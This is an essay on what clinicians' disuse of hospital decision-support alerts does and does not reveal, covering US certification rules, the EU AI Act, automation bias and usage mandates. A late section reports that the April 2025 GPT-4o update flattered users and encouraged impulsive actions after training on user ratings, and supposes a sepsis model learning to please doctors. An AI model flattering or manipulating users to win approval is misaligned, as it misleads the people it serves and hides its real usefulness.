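Monitoring can still help staff, as it seemed to at Penda when managers combined each clinician's left-in-red rate with coaching. A hospital could show people their own figures, then ask the least responsive users what is wrong with the alert before suggesting that they are at fault. It should also tell staff in advance who can see the data. Users have more reason to report problems if someone acts on what they say. Rubins and colleagues tried to reply to everyone who left written feedback through the faces and tell them what the team was doing about the problem, and they report that users appreciated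 knowing someone had received their comments.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains that the software must let users give electronic feedback on certain decision aids. Each feedback record must include at least the alert or other advice, the action taken, any comments, the user, the date and the location. These records would give a hospital much of what it needs to chart each user's responses.

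However, the requirement applies only to what ONC calls "evidence-based" tools. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) defines these as tools that follow rules, whereas "predictive" tools learn relationships from data. ONC had proposed the feedback requirement for both, but the final rule left out predictive tools, according to Drummond Group's *Unveiling Progress*. The requirement therefore covers a fixed-rule reminder about a blood test but not a machine-learning sepsis model. Similarly, neither of the two American health systems had yet built an equivalent feedback channel for its predictive models when Rubins and colleagues wrote.

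Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, including its intended use, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). In October 2026, ONC finalised a deregulatory rule that removes these "model cards" (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect in late December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). Hospitals that want this information about a new sepsis model may then have to negotiate for it.

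Someone also has to combine the records of individual clicks before they are of much use for monitoring. When ONC proposed an earlier requirement to record what users did with each alert, Wright and colleagues supported it but argued that hospitals also needed reports and tools that work across patients.

The European Union's AI Act has broader requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which can include AI in medical devices and systems that triage emergency patients. Developers must build in automatic logging and monitor the systems' performance after sale. Organisations that use the systems must monitor their operation, assign competent people to oversee them and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

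These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Even then, the Act will cover misuse more than disuse. Its human oversight rules address the risk of people relying too much on AI, and require that the person in charge be able to disregard the system's output. They don't specifically require anyone to check whether everyone is disregarding it, so a hospital could probably comply without ever calculating a response rate.

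## Whether disuse shows a conflict of goals

Suppose a hospital does calculate a response rate, and finds that half of its nurses have stopped answering a sepsis alert. It would be tempting to conclude that the developers built the alert for the wrong purpose. The reasoning might go like this:

1. Users know what they are trying to achieve.
2. They drop tools that don't serve their aims.
3. Therefore, when users drop a tool, its goal conflicts with theirs.

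Economists infer what people want from what they choose, an approach they call revealed preference. It has some appeal here because nurses know more about their work than a software developer does, and what they do with an alert may show what they think of it more reliably than what they say in a survey.

Disuse alone doesn't show that a tool's goals conflict with its users' goals. Even if people always drop tools whose goals conflict with theirs, they may also drop tools for other reasons, such as frequent crashes. For disuse to show a conflict, people would have to drop tools only when goals conflict, which is much harder to believe. The argument also assumes that the users' aims are the right ones to judge a tool by.

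### Do users know their own aims?

A nurse knows that she wants her patients to survive. But to drop a tool for the right reason, she also has to judge correctly whether it helps them, and people can be badly wrong about that even in simple cases.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on small tasks that took a minute or two. People expected a chatbot to save them about 56 seconds per task, but it saved only about 7.5, a difference that could have been chance. On the easier tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, they took ten seconds longer with the chatbot. These people overrated a tool, and a nurse who stops using a useful alert makes the opposite mistake. Still, the length of a one-minute task should be much easier to judge than whether an alert improves the survival of patients who soon move to another ward.

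Overconfidence can also mislead people. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people who rated themselves as skilled were less likely to accept sound advice, whether or not they were skilled.

The doctors in Seoul were nearly always right to override drug alerts, but they missed more than half of the few that mattered. This weakens one possible defense of the argument, that professionals are better judges than online volunteers.

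A deeper objection is that one person can want inconsistent things. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest would rather the host moved the bowl.

They model someone scrolling through a social media feed as having two selves. The impulsive self goes straight on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting enough. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay, and it also decides whether to visit at all. In the simplest version of the model, the expected benefit of a visit works out as

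(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

where v is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self, W is the value of doing something else instead, q is the chance after each item that the thoughtful self still wants more, and p is the chance that an item is tempting. The first part is the benefit from items the person wanted, and the second is the cost of the items they went on to view on impulse.

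With the invented values v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the person wants ten items per visit on average. The table shows the effect of making the items more tempting but no more valuable.

| Chance that an item is tempting | Items per visit | Benefit of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 85% | None, because the person stays away | −0.7 if they did visit |

The company running the feed would see a user's visits get longer and its usage figures improve until the user suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

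In this model, the decision to quit is a better guide to what a person wants than the time they spent scrolling, which partly supports the argument from disuse. But the kind of disuse matters. A doctor who decides that a risk calculator isn't worth opening has made something like a considered choice. A nurse who closes a pop-up in two seconds may be acting more on impulse, and if asked after her shift, she might well want the hospital to keep the alert. The model is about media rather than warnings, but *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) similarly distinguishes choosing to consult a tool regularly from relying on its advice.

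### Dropping a tool that has the right goal

People often have reasons to stop using a tool whose purpose they support. Penda's clinicians ignored red alerts partly because slow software delivered them too late, and Facebook's developers ignored Infer's nightly reports but fixed most of the issues it raised during code review. Trainees at Penn State complained about alerts for patients already on treatment. Some people stop because they lose access to a tool, and others because they have learned from it, as Penda's clinicians seemed to, and have less reason to open it.

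Reinmund and colleagues identified 11 kinds of problem and describe seven of them as reducing people's use of a tool or making that use selective. Only one of the seven is a mismatch between the tool's objective and the user's. The other six include extra work, disrupted communication and outputs that don't reach the person making the decision.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, came closer to testing the premise directly, by varying how well an AI adviser matched its user's values. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma:

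| Chatbot's recommendation | Chatbot's reasons |
|---|---|
| The option the person's values favoured | Based on the person's values |
| The option the person's values favoured | Based on a competing value |
| The opposite option | Based on the person's values |

When participants chose which chatbot they would rather ask, they most often chose the one that recommended the opposite of the option they favoured (40% of choices). Disagreement therefore needn't drive people away, perhaps because those who ask for advice want to hear the other side.

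The participants then considered using the same chatbots for new tasks. They rejected all three 12% of the time when the AI would only advise them, and 38% of the time when it would act for them. One of the three matched their values in both respects, so many of these refusals probably had a cause other than conflicting values, such as a wish to stay in control. However, the choices were hypothetical, and a questionnaire can wrongly identify the option someone favours. Some people who preferred the dissenting chatbot may simply have agreed with it.

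Even close observation may not settle why a particular person gave up. *Vibe to Code* (2026), a small study of AI in design work, describes a participant who asked an AI tool for a landing page, expecting one full of content, and got a sparse page with a single column. The participant kept adding instructions about details but lost interest when the misunderstanding remained. The researchers considered the misunderstanding the best-supported explanation, but the participant had used AI for only six months, two or three times a month, and the data couldn't rule out inexperience. Even if the misunderstanding was the cause, it wasn't a conflict of goals, since a better description of the page might have fixed it.

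Someone defending the argument could widen the meaning of "goal". If a nurse's goal is to help her patients without wasting time, a slow or repetitive alert conflicts with it. But this keeps the premise true only by counting every fault as a conflict of goals. The hospital would still need to find out whether to speed up the software, remove the repeated alerts or choose a different prediction target.

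### Whose aims count?

A tool can conflict with its users' aims because it protects someone else. A speeding alert, for example, is there partly to protect pedestrians. If a driver who wants to speed switches it off, that is evidence of a conflict of goals, but not a reason to redesign the alert.

Users' aims can also be better than the aims a tool was built to serve. The Nevada nurse who went against his hospital's protocol by refusing to give fluids to a dialysis patient was acting in her interest. People can reasonably disagree about which aim is better, as they might about the Virginia judges who gave young offenders lighter sentences than their risk scores indicated. A record of disuse would look much the same in all of these cases.

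Sometimes the conflict is between people at the same organisation. A participant in one of Reinmund and colleagues' workshops said that evaluating an AI tool for eye doctors had revealed a dispute over a clinician's right to disagree. Changing the tool's predictions would not have resolved that dispute.

### What each cause would look like

It is hard to tell from disuse alone why people stopped using a tool, but the details may help. The patterns below are expected effects of each cause, not findings.

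| Cause of disuse | Over time | Across users | Across cases | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal mismatch | Starts early and continues after accuracy improves | Similar among people with the same job | Concentrated where the two aims diverge | Worse by the tool's measure, better by the users' |
| False alarms | Grows as users see errors, and may ease after a fix | Greatest where true cases are rare | Concentrated in alerts that are usually wrong | Little harm from most ignored alerts |
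| Slow or late output | Rises and falls with the delays | Affects everyone on the slow system | Concentrated in late alerts | Staff have often acted already |
| Redundancy | Grows as staff gain experience | Greatest among senior staff | Concentrated in obvious cases | Patients do just as well |
| Lost access | Starts suddenly | Confined to one ward, device or group | Affects all cases alike | Worse, if the tool was helping |
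| Lessons learned | Grows gradually | Greatest among people who once used the tool often | Concentrated in problems the tool used to catch | Errors stay low without the tool |
| Overload or habit | Grows with the number of alerts | Greatest among people who get the most alerts | Affects serious and trivial alerts alike | Staff miss some true cases |
| Overconfidence | Can grow even if the advice is sound | Greatest among people who rate themselves highly | Concentrated in cases that seem easy | Errors in cases where users felt sure |

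Usage records alone may not be enough to separate these causes. For example, senior doctors could skip a tool when a case looks easy because the tool is redundant or because they are overconfident. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the doctors were right about those cases.

Causes of disuse can also overlap. Epic's first sepsis model was trained partly to predict clinicians' own suspicions, so some of its alerts were redundant. A hospital that saw only the redundancy might try to send the alerts earlier, even though the model needed a different prediction target.

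### How much disuse should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that 20% of deployments have a goal mismatch, and that silent disuse occurs in 80% of those and 40% of the others. Suppose also that some more specific pattern, such as disuse concentrated in cases where the two aims diverge, occurs in 48% of mismatched deployments and 8% of the others. Among 1,000 deployments, we would expect these numbers:

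| Observation | Mismatched deployments (200) | Other deployments (800) | Chance of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent disuse | 160 | 320 | 33% |
| Disuse with the specific pattern | 96 | 64 | 60% |
| Steady use | 40 | 480 | 8% |

Silent disuse alone raises the chance of a mismatch from 20% to 33%, so two out of three deployments with silent disuse would have some other problem. The specific pattern is six times as likely when there is a mismatch as when there isn't, so it raises the chance from 20% to 60%.

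Multiplying odds gives the same results. A 20% chance of a mismatch is odds of 1 to 4. Disuse is twice as likely under a mismatch, which makes the odds 2 to 4, or 33%. The specific pattern is six times as likely under a mismatch, which raises the original odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. Multiplying by both 2 and 6 would count the disuse twice, because the pattern already includes it.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If only 5% of deployments had a mismatch, disuse would raise the chance of one to about 10%, and the specific pattern would raise it to 24%. A hospital with good reason to trust a tool's prediction target should therefore suspect other faults first, even if most of its staff have stopped using the tool.

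### Steady use doesn't show that a tool fits

In the invented example, steady use lowers the chance of a mismatch from 20% to 8%, which is quite reassuring. But that depends on people noticing when a tool fails them and being free to stop using it. People often don't notice, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared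 with 85% for doctors with error-free advice. Since the other three cases had no planted errors, the drop on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large.

About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. A count of how many consulted it would therefore not have shown that the flawed advice made diagnoses worse.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Jabbour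 and colleagues found a similar but much smaller difference. Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 among physicians.

Other results are less alarming. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. The rate would be higher among only the assessments where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. The AI led experts to correct a mistaken judgement in 29 assessments, so on this measure it did slightly more harm than good.

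*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot in real clinics. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had helped with the consultation, and it did little better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that doctors didn't adopt the chatbot's assessments directly. But the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot, so the result doesn't show that they were using it well.

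Automation bias varies a lot between settings, and the laboratory figures may exaggerate it. But it also occurs outside the laboratory, since Penda's clinicians in Kenya acted on more of the harmful advice than of the beneficial advice.

Using a tool can also make people more likely to use it again. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without a chatbot, then let them choose whether to use it for two easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, although it saved no time on average. A hospital that saw a similar rise in use might mistake it for growing satisfaction.

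### When use becomes the target

Managers can make usage figures even less informative by rewarding use. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. The mandate got more people to try the assistant, but employees' monthly totals clustered at the threshold, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

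The company later lowered the target to 100, one branch at a time, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had changed with those that hadn't yet. The lower target reduced queries by 30%, and about 90% of that reduction was in repeated or off-task queries. If the 31% figure applies to the same branches, nearly all of the padding disappeared, while genuine use barely changed.

Monthly sales also rose by 7% among sales staff. The time saved probably can't explain all of that, because at 200 queries a month, about 62 would be padding, and even at two minutes each those would take only about two hours.

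Ranking employees can have the same effect without a formal requirement. Fortune (2026) reported in May that an employee at Meta had built a leaderboard ranking about 85,000 workers by how many tokens, or small chunks of text, they had AI models read or write. Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Amazon told its staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but some worried that managers were watching it anyway. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped their tracking after employees gave AI useless tasks.

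Some people inflate their use just to avoid standing out. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Microsoft software engineer who did so because they didn't want to be seen as using too few tokens.

If a mandate in the invented example led people to keep using 70% of mismatched tools and 80% of the others, seeing steady use would lower the estimated chance of a mismatch only from 20% to 18%. Disuse would also become less informative, because whether people stopped would depend partly on how much they feared their manager.

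Peer scoring isn't always counterproductive. Penda ranked clinicians by unresolved red alerts, which came closer to measuring good care than a token count does, and it could check the ranking against independent doctors' ratings.

### When approval becomes the target

Developers can also go wrong by training AI to win users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

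OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring ones. For this update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

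A small number of users who tested the new model before its release also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

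The OpenAI case shows that people can approve of a model that is bad for them, at least at first. OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

A hospital that retrained a sepsis model so that doctors accepted more of its alerts would face a similar risk. Doctors are most likely to accept an alert when they already suspect sepsis, so the model could learn to raise alerts mainly for those patients. Overrides would fall and staff might be happier, but they would rarely learn anything new from the alerts.

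### Fix the tool or persuade its users?

A hospital that finds its staff ignoring an alert can treat the disuse as a fault in the tool, as Google does when developers ignore a warning, or as a problem with staff adoption that managers should correct.

The case for blaming the tool first is partly practical. Developers can fix a fault once for everyone, whereas managers have to keep coaching staff and train each new employee. Bad alerts also burden users, who often can't change them. When most alerts are irrelevant, as the allergy alerts in Alabama seemed to be, telling doctors to pay more attention would mostly waste their time.

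The argument for correcting uptake is that people can ignore good advice, and someone else may be harmed as a result. Penda's red alerts, for example, made little difference until the company both sped up the software and coached its clinicians. Habits can also keep people from trying a useful tool, which is why some managers favour incentives. But if a tool gives bad advice, persuading more people to follow it will do more harm. The trial in Pakistan suggests that training people to be critical isn't enough protection.

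Both approaches are better judged by the decision rule than by whether they raise use. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when an AI tool is useful to clinicians. Under the decision rule, the hospital should try to increase uptake if the alerts people ignored were worth answering, and change the tool if they weren't.

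To find out, the hospital could first check that staff received the alerts in time. It could then ask independent clinicians to review a random sample of answered and ignored alerts, without knowing which had been ignored. The reviewers would judge whether each alert was correct, whether it gave staff new information, and whether acting on it would have benefited the patient. The Seoul review supported both positions, so it would be sensible there to remove irrelevant alerts and help doctors recognise the relevant ones.

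If the review leaves the cause unclear, the hospital could run an experiment. It could improve the alert on some wards, coach staff on others, do both on a third set and leave a fourth unchanged. The tool was probably at fault if patients do better where the alert improved, and uptake was probably part of the problem if they do better where staff were coached. The hospital should compare treatment delays, unnecessary antibiotics and deaths, not just response rates, because coaching could lead staff to respond to more alerts without helping patients.

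If neither change helps, and staff still reject accurate and timely alerts mainly when their aims differ from the tool's, a conflict of goals is the likely explanation. The hospital then has to decide which aim should prevail, and should ask both nurses and patients first.
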